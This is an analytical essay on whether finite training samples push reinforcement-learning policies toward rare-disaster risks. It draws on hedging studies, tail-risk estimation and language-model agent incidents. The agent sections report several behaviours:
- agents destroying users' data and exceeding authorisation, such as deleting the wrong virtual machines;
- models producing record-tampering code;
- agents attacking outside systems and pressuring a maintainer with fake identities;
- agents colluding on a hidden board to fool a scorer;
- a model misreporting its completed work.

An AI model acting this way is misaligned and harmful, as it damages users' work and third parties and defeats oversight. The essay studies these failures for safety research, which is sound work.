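Suppose the price rises by $1 on 60% of paths and falls by $1 on 40%, and λ is 1. The best bet is to hold about 0.2 shares. The rising paths then get a total weight of 0.6 × e^(−0.2), or 0.49, and the falling paths 0.4 × e^(0.2), also 0.49. With these equal weights, no position makes money on average. The network still trains on every simulated price path, but it no longer has a trend to exploit.

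On 100,000 simulated paths based on an index of large eurozone companies, the method reduced the average profit from buying or selling options to less than the cost of trading. With another simulator, the researchers trained an ordinary hedge and a reweighted one for the same option, then shifted the probabilities of the paths against the ordinary hedge. A fairly small shift made the ordinary hedge's results much worse but hardly changed those of the reweighted hedge. Because the researchers chose the shift to hurt the ordinary hedge, the test shows that its bet is fragile, but not how often that bet would fail in a real market.

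### Hedging under different measures of risk

*Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?* (François, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the speculation depends on how training measures risk. The researchers trained networks to hedge a call option on a share priced at 100. The option lasted 63 trading days and sold for 3.16. Training minimized the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst x% of cases. The researchers varied x from 99 to 5, then subtracted the delta hedge from the trained hedge to isolate the position the network had added.

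| Worst fraction counted in training | Extra position's average gain | Extra position's average gain in its own worst fraction | Correlation between trained hedge and delta hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.37 | 1.31 | −0.27 |
| 80% | 1.37 | 0.81 | −0.27 |
| 50% | 1.37 | −0.07 | −0.27 |
| 15% | −0.04 | −1.21 | 0.94 |
| 5% | −0.37 | −2.12 | 0.97 |

When training counted at least half of the outcomes, the network largely stopped hedging. Its extra position made a high average profit but could occasionally lose heavily. When training counted only the worst 15% of outcomes or fewer, the trained hedge stayed close to the delta hedge and reduced the risk a little further. The extra position then lost money on average, as expected of a position that works like insurance.

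The average gain is almost identical in the first three rows, which suggests that the network had reached its borrowing limit of 100, enough to hold about one share. Selling a call while holding one share puts a bank in the same position as selling a put, since it keeps a fixed sum if the price rises and bears the loss if the price falls. So the network's strategy probably amounted to selling crash insurance, although François and colleagues don't describe it that way.

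They also doubt that Buehler and colleagues' method is enough to prevent speculation. At the 50% setting, the extra position lost slightly in its own worst half of outcomes, so it doesn't meet their formal definition of a statistical arbitrage, though it behaves much like one. But the reweighting is designed to remove any strategy with a positive average gain after trading costs, and this one gained 1.37 on average, so the reweighting should remove it too.

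### Whether the speculation counts as drift

The extra position meets most of the conditions for drift. The network could learn it, it earned a premium, and it had negative skew. But drift also requires the losses to be rare relative to the sample, and François and colleagues trained on 400,000 simulated paths. Large losses occurred during training and counted in full, but the profits outweighed them. The average gain persisted on 100,000 new paths.

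In the simulator, the bet was profitable on average, and it was a mistake only because the bank wanted a hedge. The mistake came from a score that used the wrong measure of risk, not from missed exposure or drift, and changing the measure was enough to fix it.

The answer may be different in a real market, because all 400,000 paths came from a model fitted to S&P 500 data from 2016 to 2020. In that model, the share gains about 0.06% a day, or roughly 15% a year. Simulating more paths would not show whether that trend will last.

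Suppose selling puts earns 4% in most years and loses everything one year in 20, for an average loss of 1.2% a year. A ten-year history has a 60% chance of containing no bad year. If a simulator is built from such a history, every path it generates will show a profit unless its designers add losses that the history doesn't contain. Generating more paths doesn't help, because they all draw on the same ten years of data.

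The hedges described by Buehler and colleagues are therefore the best candidate for drift among these studies. Training moves toward a risky position because a limited history makes it look profitable. But the trend may be real, and then the bet is worth taking for someone who can bear the losses. The method also targets errors in the average return, which can occur without any hidden disaster.

A direct test would start from a market model with a known crash rate. Researchers would generate price histories of different lengths, build a simulator from each one, train hedges on it, and measure how much those hedges lose in the original model's crashes. If short histories cause drift, hedges trained on them should lose more in crashes than hedges trained on long ones. Neither hedging study varied the length of the history. The humanoid experiment varied the number of test episodes, but its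 selection rule allowed no premium.

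## Evidence from language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and browse the web to finish a task. Developers often train such agents by rewarding them for finishing tasks. For example, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to train the model behind its Codex agent, and the model keeps running tests until they pass, according to the *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025).

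A reward like this could favor shortcuts. Suppose an agent finds that someone else's unsaved changes are blocking its work. It finishes 90% of such tasks if it overwrites the changes and 80% if it stops to ask. The changes are usually worthless, but in one task in 1,000 they are the only copy of a week's work.

Overwriting then usually earns extra reward but occasionally causes a large loss, like the risky policy in earlier examples. But in a training environment without real users, nobody can lose a week's work, so the loss never lowers the reward. By the three-cause test, the problem would be the conditions or the score, so more episodes wouldn't help.

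If agents drift toward risk because training contains too few episodes, each case should meet four conditions. The harm should be absent from the training episodes, the shortcut should score higher than safer behavior, agents should take the shortcut more often as training proceeds, and more episodes of the same kind should have revealed the harm. Checking these conditions can help distinguish this explanation from the others.

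### Overwriting a user's work

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the task. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI addressed this during reinforcement learning by having a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarding the agent for leaving them alone. OpenAI also instructed the agent to ask about conflicts.

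*ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* reports that the share of tests in which the agent avoided destructive actions rose from 66% to 76% to 88% over successive models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) adds a harder test, in which an agent must undo its own changes after a long task without disturbing those made by the user.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
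|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided destructive actions | 76% | 88% | 86% |
| Preserved the user's work after a long task | 18% | 8% | 53% |
| Undid its own changes perfectly after a long task | 9% | 1% | 18% |

GPT-5.3-Codex did better than its predecessor on the ordinary test but worse on the long one, so the benefit of the new training doesn't seem to have carried over to long tasks. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI trained on long tasks with simulated user work, did much better. The models differ in other ways, but the results suggest that agents need practice in the conditions where the harm occurs. More training episodes without user edits would have taught them little about protecting such edits.

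OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026, avoided overwriting data in 83% of tests, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had stopped relying on extra cautious instructions and trained Sol to be careful without them. The system card doesn't give the number of tests. With 200 per model, the 5-point gap would be only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

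The same test could also measure the premium. Overwriting data would have earned one if attempts that did it finished more often than other attempts at the same task. Each model finished the task without overwriting anything in 44% of tests. Among attempts that avoided overwriting, GPT-5.5 therefore finished half and Sol finished 53%. OpenAI doesn't report how often the attempts that did overwrite data finished.

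### Going beyond the request

OpenAI also compared the two models on its employees' coding work. It cut off records of earlier sessions partway and had both models continue from the same point in a simulated environment. An automated monitor rated any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

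Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real internal use. In one case, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran the cleanup on three others, which may have destroyed some unsaved work.

These actions were still rare. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the highest rate in OpenAI's chart was about 0.25% of tasks. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a blog post, puts the rate of destructive actions at 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. At Sol's rate, a test of 1,000 tasks would have an 83% chance of recording none. But a training run with a million similar tasks would contain about 190, so a shortage of episodes in training probably doesn't explain the behavior, unless the training tasks were very different.

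OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings explains part of the increase. The effect can also be stronger when Sol's instructions emphasize persistence. Persistence is a plausible source of a premium because it helps an agent finish hard tasks but can also lead it to exceed its instructions.

The comparison between releases is weaker evidence that training caused the increase. *GPT-5.5 is not just better model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, though nearly all of the difference was low in severity. Two increases in a row are consistent with drift, but successive models also differ in their training data and instructions. Not every kind of misconduct increased, since Sol misrepresented how much work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in simulated ChatGPT conversations.

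### Harmful code during training

In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tracked harmful behavior while training eight small language models on ordinary programming problems. They rewarded correct programs and added background information that might prompt a model to act harmfully, such as a warning that developers would abandon it if its recorded accuracy was poor. They used automated checks to detect code that changed the accuracy records, deleted files or used up the computer's memory.

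In one set of 36 prompts, the background didn't suggest any harmful action. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still produced harmful code at least once for 74.4% of these prompts, while the other seven models did so for 3.3% to 29.2%. The share of programs that were harmful could be much lower, because a prompt counts even if only one of its programs is harmful. If training on each prompt involved 2,000 programs, one harmful program in 1,500 would be enough to reach 74%.

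The researchers tracked the share of harmful programs over 60 training steps for one prompt, which explicitly told Llama to leak sensitive data. When only correct code earned a reward, the harmful share fell quickly, then stayed low but above zero. Programs that leaked data usually did nothing else, so they failed the programming problem and earned less. When the researchers added a reward for following instructions, the harmful share rose.

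The share of harmful programs fell when harm lowered the score and rose when harm raised it, as the drift argument predicts. However, the second scoring rule rewarded the model for obeying a harmful instruction, so the score itself was wrong and the harm wasn't hidden. The result also comes from one prompt and one model.

### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

On July 28, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity test. Agents were supposed to solve a challenge on a simulated network, but some had acted against real people and organizations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

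| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

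These rates may not apply in other settings. AISI had allowed internet access, switched off the developers' security filters, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some prompts also wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within the rules. The runs weren't fully independent, because later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. But misconfigured prompts can't fully explain why agents overstepped, since they also did so in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge within the rules.

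### The attack on Hugging Face

Also in July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The evaluation nonprofit METR examined the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

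Failures among the 700 agents were correlated. Of the 533 that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. One agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others, a risk that testing each agent alone would miss.

Task difficulty seems to have contributed heavily. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. A task in that group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one outside it. Reece (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that agents "rarely 'gave up'", even when a task appeared impossible, and that some took greater risks as they used more reasoning effort.

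Training on impossible tasks would favor cheating, because honest attempts always fail. The effect could be especially strong with methods such as GRPO, which get no training signal from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. If 1% of attempts at an impossible task succeed by cheating, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. Only those groups change the model, and they all make it more likely to cheat.

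This is an inference about how such behavior could arise, not a finding about OpenAI's training. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes reward hacking (earning reward in unintended ways) as a common problem in training and evaluations, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training produced the behavior.

Some evidence suggests that related behavior had already appeared in training. According to OpenAI, the model behind most of the activity came from reinforcement learning that began in May and June. The company also said in a public presentation that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Wijk and colleagues mention this claim but did not investigate it. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, suspects that the timing is key to explaining the incident.

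Staff also carried on after an early warning, as happened with the shuttle's eroded O-rings. On June 27, more than a week before the test that led to the attack, a monitoring tool flagged agents using a message board, but staff decided to let the evaluation then under way continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

### Accidents in everyday use

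Agents have also destroyed data while doing ordinary work. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that a coding agent erased a company's database in nine seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a professor who asked Anthropic's Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes. Claude deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. He later recovered the files from a backup.

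The cause of an incident is sometimes disputed. In October 2026, a Swedish newspaper's sources said that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a television series, but the broadcaster blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* has the largest count of incidents. Its results are summarized in a Russian news report, RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*. Cyera examined 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 involved companies. Agents caused actual damage in 137 cases, including 65 in which they deleted data. They nearly always had access to a command line or code repository and did not ask for confirmation before dangerous commands. Cyera estimates that requiring human approval for irreversible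 actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases, but it sells data security and has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

### Answers to the four questions

| Case | Was the harm absent from training? | Did the shortcut earn a premium? | Did its rate rise with training? | Would more episodes of the same kind have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex models overwriting users' edits | Probably, before OpenAI added simulated users | Unknown | It fell after targeted training on the ordinary test | No, if the episodes contained no users' edits |
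| Sol going beyond employees' requests | Unknown | Plausibly, through persistence | Higher than in GPT-5.5, but unknown within one training run | Yes, with a monitor |
| Llama leaking data | No | Only when following instructions earned a reward | It rose with that reward and fell without it | It was already visible |
| Agents acting on the live internet in AISI's test | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes; it appeared within 122 runs |
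| The attack on Hugging Face | Unsanctioned message boards had appeared; the rest is unknown | Plausibly, on impossible tasks | Unknown | Yes, if agents could communicate and someone was watching |
| Agents deleting data in everyday use | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Only if the tests included data worth losing |

None of the cases meets all the conditions for drift caused by too few episodes. The Llama experiment provides the strongest evidence for a premium, but the harm in it was common. Harm was rare in OpenAI's replayed sessions, which are the best evidence on that point, but nobody has published the premium or the rate of harm at different points in Sol's training.

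A wrong score, such as one that deducts nothing for lost files, explains several cases at least as well as finite sampling does. OpenAI's simulated user added both the missing situation and a reward for handling it well, so its success doesn't show which omission was the main problem.

Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic all traced incidents to test environments that mistakenly had internet access. That access explains how the agents could reach real systems, but not why they attacked them. One possible reason is that an agent in a hacking test treats every system it finds as part of the test.

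Some of the behavior may come from text that models learned to imitate before reinforcement learning began. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Llama on a small set of documents, some of which described a situation that might prompt harmful behavior. They then trained it on ordinary coding problems that didn't mention the situation. Some harmful behavior appeared during this later training when at least 30% of the documents had described the situation, rewritten to resemble news articles and similar text, but none appeared at 10%. Human programmers also delete files that get in their way, so agents could have learned this from examples.

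The simplest explanation for the professor's lost notes is that the agent made a mistake. Deleting them didn't help correct the page numbers, so the risk brought no obvious gain. A capable agent can make such mistakes without any training pressure toward risk, just as a careful person can delete the wrong folder.

### Comparing checkpoints

Incident reports can't establish how often agents fail, because they rarely include the number of tasks that went well. If agents caused 100 incidents in 10 million tasks one year and 500 in 100 million the next, the number of incidents would rise fivefold while the rate halved. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* cites the 44 cases in METR's database by May 2026, a count that has the same limitation.

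A change in the rate would also be hard to interpret, since newer agents often have wider permissions and harder tasks. A fall would not necessarily be reassuring. METR (2026) warned in its review of GPT-5.6 Sol that if future models show much less misconduct, they may have learned to evade detection.

METR has called for investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misconduct, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A comparison of checkpoints could help answer that:

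1. Save copies of the model at regular intervals during several training runs.
2. Have every copy continue the same set of half-finished tasks with the same instructions and permissions.
3. Count harmful actions with a monitor that has no effect on the reward.
4. For each task, compare the reward for attempts that take the shortcut with the reward for those that don't.

The test would have to be large. At the rates reported for GPT-5.5 and Sol, 10,000 tasks per checkpoint would produce about 0.3 and 1.9 destructive actions on average, too few to compare reliably. With 100,000 tasks, the expected numbers would be 3 and 19.

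If the earliest checkpoint already took the shortcut as often as the last, imitation or earlier training would be a better explanation than the reward. If the rate rose only in runs where the shortcut earned more reward, the reward would be the likely cause. If the rate rose even when the shortcut earned no extra reward, the model might instead be forgetting its earlier safety training.

If agents take a shortcut more often as training continues and earn extra reward for it, the cause may be either a sample with too few episodes in which the shortcut does harm or a score that fails to penalize the harm. To tell these apart, researchers could deliberately include episodes in which the shortcut destroys something valuable and check whether the reward falls. If it doesn't, the score is wrong. If it falls by enough to outweigh the extra reward the shortcut usually earns, training with more of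 these episodes should make the shortcut less common.

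## Which training and testing conditions change the outcome

Adding episodes in which a shortcut does harm works only if the developer knows what harm to add. Other measures against drift require something different, such as knowledge of the true disaster rate or a judge who can recognize a disaster. Most of these measures fail in a predictable way without what they require.

### Training on the worst outcomes

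Ordinary training maximizes the average reward, so a rare loss counts only in proportion to its frequency. Risk-sensitive training gives bad outcomes more weight. A common version, used in one of the hedging studies, relies on CVaR, the average over a stated worst fraction of cases. In the two-policy example, the risky policy's disasters are exactly the worst 0.1% of its episodes, so its true CVaR at that level is about −499, compared with 1.0 for the safe policy.

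But a tester has to estimate CVaR from a sample, and in 1,000 episodes the worst 0.1% is a single episode. There is a 37% chance that no disaster occurs in those episodes. Even the worst episode then earns 1.2, so the risky policy looks better by CVaR too. In a test of fewer than 2,500 episodes, switching from the average to CVaR never changes the choice, because the risky policy scores worse on both measures if a disaster occurs and better on both if none does.

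CVaR does help in longer tests. With 3,000 episodes, one disaster no longer cancels the premium, so the risky policy has the higher average in 20% of tests. The worst 0.1% is three episodes, and one disaster among them lowers the CVaR to about −165. A tester who ranks by CVaR therefore picks the risky policy only when it has no disasters, which happens in 5% of tests.

However, selecting policies by CVaR also rules out some risks worth taking. If the disaster rate were one in a million, the risky policy would have the higher average, but its true CVaR would be about 0.7, still below the safe policy's 1.0.

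### Extending the observed tail

Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics, uses large observed losses to estimate how bad still rarer ones could be. It relies on a theorem that, for many distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a single family of curves, the generalized Pareto distributions. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold u that losses exceed fairly often, such as in 10% of episodes.
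2. Record how far each of those losses exceeds u.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to these excesses. Its scale, σ, sets their typical size, and its shape, ξ, sets how slowly the tail thins out.
4. Calculate the average loss in the worst fraction of cases:

   average loss ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

Here s is the fraction of losses above u divided by the worst fraction of interest. The formula holds only when ξ is below 1, because the average is otherwise infinite. When ξ is zero, a logarithm replaces the last term.

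The worst 0.1% of 2,000 episodes is only two episodes, but 200 might have losses above a threshold of 10. With σ at 5, the estimated average loss in the worst 0.1% is about 63 if ξ is 0.2 and about 129 if ξ is 0.4, so a modest error in the shape parameter ξ can double the estimate. Raising the threshold makes the theorem's approximation more accurate but leaves fewer losses for estimating ξ.

Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, built this estimate into gradient training. In their first test, the policy was a single number and each update used 2,000 episodes, so the standard estimate of the worst 0.2% relied on only four episodes. The extreme-value method approached the best policy faster, and its advantage grew as the tail became fatter. The test favored this method because the losses followed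 a generalized Pareto distribution exactly.

They then had the policy choose how much of one kind of risk to remove from an option a bank had sold, when removing it was expensive. With 1,000 simulated price paths per update, the worst 0.1% was again a single path, and the extreme-value method made much smaller errors than the standard one. With 10,000 paths, the gap narrowed. Neither method settled on the best policy.

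*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) extended the method to neural networks. The networks hedged a call option that pays out only if a share priced at 100 ends above 140. The simulated share price occasionally jumps upward, by about half on average. Both networks in the table were trained to minimize the average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases. The extreme paths are the roughly one in 1,000 with the largest option payoffs. A negative loss is a profit.

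| Hedging loss | Standard estimate | Extreme-value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average on ordinary paths | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 95th percentile on ordinary paths | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Average on extreme paths | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile on extreme paths | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest on extreme paths | 114.27 | 84.36 |

An ordinary test could hardly have shown the difference. Saving 7.46 on one path in 1,000 changes the overall average by less than 0.01.

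However, Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that this does not imply an equal reduction in overall risk. In a related experiment, networks trained in the two ways ended with similar CVaRs, the quantity both were trained to minimize. The extreme-value network may have done better on the largest price rises and worse on some other costly paths. Its advantage on extreme paths also persisted when the number of training paths rose from 50,000 to 400,000, which suggests that a shortage of extreme losses was not the only reason for it.

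### Disasters unlike anything in the sample

Extreme-value theory can extrapolate a tail only if the sample contains the beginning of it. Suppose the risky policy's ordinary rewards vary around 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the sample contains no disasters, a good fit would put the average of the worst 0.1% of rewards at about 0.86, but the true average is about −499. The fit describes only the ordinary variation, which is unrelated to the disaster. If the safe policy's rewards vary by the same amount, its estimate is 0.66, so the risky policy still scores 0.2 higher.

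The method is more promising when smaller losses lead up to the large one. A hospital robot's record of how closely it passed people might help estimate how often it will hit someone, because a collision is the extreme case of passing too close. That record wouldn't help estimate the risk of battery fires. In the hedging study, about 2.5% of training paths contained a price jump, and the extreme test paths came from the same market model. The results therefore don't show how the networks would perform in a new kind of disaster.

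### Making disasters more frequent

A developer with an adjustable simulator can also use importance sampling in training, which means making disasters more common and giving each one less weight. Suppose the developer raises the risky policy's disaster rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. Each disaster then gets a weight of 0.01, and each risky episode without a disaster gets a weight of 0.999/0.9, or 1.11. The weighted average is still 0.7.

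The typical update now favors the safe policy. In a batch with 32 risky episodes, two weighted disasters are enough to bring the risky policy's average below the safe policy's 1.0. The chance of at least two is 84%, so 84% of updates push toward the safe policy, compared with 3% under ordinary sampling.

Without the weights, training would overstate the probability of the disaster a hundredfold, and would select against the risky policy even if the true rate were low enough to make it the better choice. The simulated robot learned a safer speed when damage became more common, which shows the benefit of making disasters more frequent in training, but a developer who makes them too frequent will get an overly cautious policy.

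To set the weights, the developer must know the true disaster rate, at least roughly. The risky policy is worth more than the safe one when its disaster rate is below 1 in 2,500. If the developer believes the rate is 1 in 10,000, the risky policy's weighted average comes to 1.15 and training favors it again, however many disasters are simulated.

The simulator can also learn which events to make more frequent. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for testing a finished policy. The method adjusts the environment at every step, whereas the earlier humanoid tests adjusted only the starting conditions. It makes an event more likely in proportion to how much that event raises the estimated chance of failure.

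In a small grid world with lava, where the agent failed about four times in 1,000, the method needed 552 episodes on average to reach a stable estimate, compared with 19,306 for random testing. The reduction in time steps was smaller, about ninefold, because its episodes were longer.

Xu and colleagues had to specify in advance what counted as a failure, and their simulator had to be able to produce it. If a simulator can't produce an event, multiplying the event's frequency leaves it at zero. Training in a driving simulator without children can't prepare a car for a child running into the road, no matter how often the developer simulates collisions with adults. In finance, Davar and colleagues point out that nobody may know which market movements to make more frequent for a large portfolio of complicated options.

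Adversarial training instead searches for situations in which the policy fails and adds them to the training data, usually without weighting them by how likely they are. It is therefore better suited to failures that are unacceptable however rare than to risks that might be worth taking. According to *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), training against one search method generally gives only weak protection against another. KataGo, for example, learned to stop the ring attacks it had trained on but still lost to new versions of them.

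Finding a failure doesn't show how common it is, as with the humanoid's falls. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also points out this limit. The frequency matters in the two-policy example, where one policy is the better choice if the disaster rate is 1 in 1,000 and the other is better if it is 1 in a billion.

### Forecasting rare failures of language models

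A language model samples its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer on one attempt and a harmful one on the next. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly look safe if a tester tries it once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measured each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer. Testers can use this probability to judge how close a model is to failure even when every recorded answer is harmless.

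They then used the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast the riskiest prompt in a much larger deployment. They found that −ln(−ln p) for the riskiest prompt, where p is its probability of producing the harmful answer, rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fitted that line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extended it to the size of the deployment.

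For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method predicts that it will shrink by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The riskiest prompt in 100,000 should have a probability of about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72% of the time.

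The method's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures come from the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Forecasts were also worse when no prompt in the small test had made the model favor the harmful choice, which is when developers need them most. In multiple-choice tests of whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, the average error in the highest probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 in these cases.

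Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source and did not study what happens when users' behavior changes. Even with a shared source, a small test may not be representative. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show mathematically that the forecast will be too low if the deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that is missing from the test. On real prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried.

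Testers can also estimate the probability of a harmful answer directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this with importance sampling. The method draws samples from a version of the model steered toward harmful answers, then weights them to correct for the steering. This requires far fewer samples, but it works one prompt at a time, so testers still need the right prompts.

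### Optimizing against the forecast

A forecast of hidden risk would be most useful if developers could train or choose models by it, but using it that way might make it less reliable. Suppose a developer compares 20 equally risky models and keeps the one with the lowest forecast. If each forecast has an independent 34% chance of being too low, at least one almost certainly will be, and the developer will choose a model whose risk is underestimated. The optimizer's curse therefore affects estimates of risk too.

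Schwarzer and Niekum trained models to make the forecast accurate. Each training step repeats the following procedure:

1. Split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set.
2. Forecast the deployment set's highest risk scores from the test set's highest scores.
3. Compare the forecast with the actual scores, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error.
4. Block any part of the adjustment that would directly raise a risk score.

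In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of prompts were attacks optimized against the model, so a small test set usually contained none of them. On passwords kept out of training, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, and the error itself by a factor of about 8. Ordinary safety training cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a grid world with rare traps, the method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, and the error itself by a factor of about 4. Ordinary reward training cut the squared error there by about the same factor as the method.

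When the researchers trained without the last step in the procedure and kept the same split throughout, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking a held-out password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Part of the improvement in the forecast came from the model becoming more likely to leak passwords.

With the safeguard, the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. But much of the gain in accuracy may have come from moving the risk scores closer together, which shrinks any forecast error. In a harder version of the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum tried to adjust for this and found that the model's squared error was about five times larger than before training. A gentler method, which kept the scores' values and spread close to the originals, still reduced the error by a factor of 3.45. They treat the adjustment as a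 diagnostic and say that other reasonable adjustments could give different values.

Training could also have lowered the risk score without making the model safer. The score covered only the first word of each reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. Before training, 388 leaked the password, and afterward none did. Training also improved the forecasts of five methods that it hadn't used.

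So optimizing against this forecast doesn't necessarily make it less accurate, at least on the kinds of input used in training. But the training sets included the rare attacks, which someone had to know about beforehand. The results don't show that the forecast would stay accurate for kinds of attack left out of training.

### Inspecting the policy itself

A fund's positions can reveal a risk that doesn't show in its returns, and a neural network's internal activity might similarly reveal a risk that doesn't show in its sampled outputs. Wu and Hilton tested this idea on three small language models with up to four layers. They tried to estimate the probability that a random input would make a model output a particular word, using words whose true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true values by running each model on about 4 billion inputs, then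 allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

One method can estimate the probability of a rare output without an example of it. The method records the model's internal state just before the model chooses a word, and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent, so that any first part can be combined with any second part. A thousand recorded states give a million combinations, and the estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the rare output.

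This method did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling, which looks for inputs that produce the word. Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because a search can fail. For example, some functions scramble their inputs so thoroughly that finding an input with a given output is practically impossible. The probability of that output is still easy to calculate by treating the function as random. A developer could also train a model to lower the estimate without first finding a failure.

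The method depends on the two parts being independent. The estimate could be far too high if a dangerous output requires kinds of internal activity that rarely occur together, and far too low if the parts tend to become extreme at the same time. These experiments covered single words and random strings of text, which is far from predicting whether an agent will delete someone's files.

### Learning with catastrophes

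Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different approach for events so bad that they must not happen even once. He assumes that developers have a judge who can look at a complete episode, real or imagined, and decide whether it is catastrophic. Training can then use catastrophes that have never occurred:

1. Search all possible environments for one in which the current policy causes a catastrophe.
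2. If the search finds one, add that episode to the training data with a negative reward, and train again.
3. When the search finds no more, let the policy act in the real world.

In the two-policy example, this procedure would reject the risky policy because of a single imagined disaster, no matter how long the policy's clean record was. By design, it would do so even if the disaster rate were one in a million.

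Searching every environment is impossible in practice. A more realistic approach trains an adversary to control the environment and rewards it for causing catastrophes. The policy acts in the real world only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row. But those failures are also a finite sample with no catastrophes, and they provide little evidence of safety if the adversary is weak.

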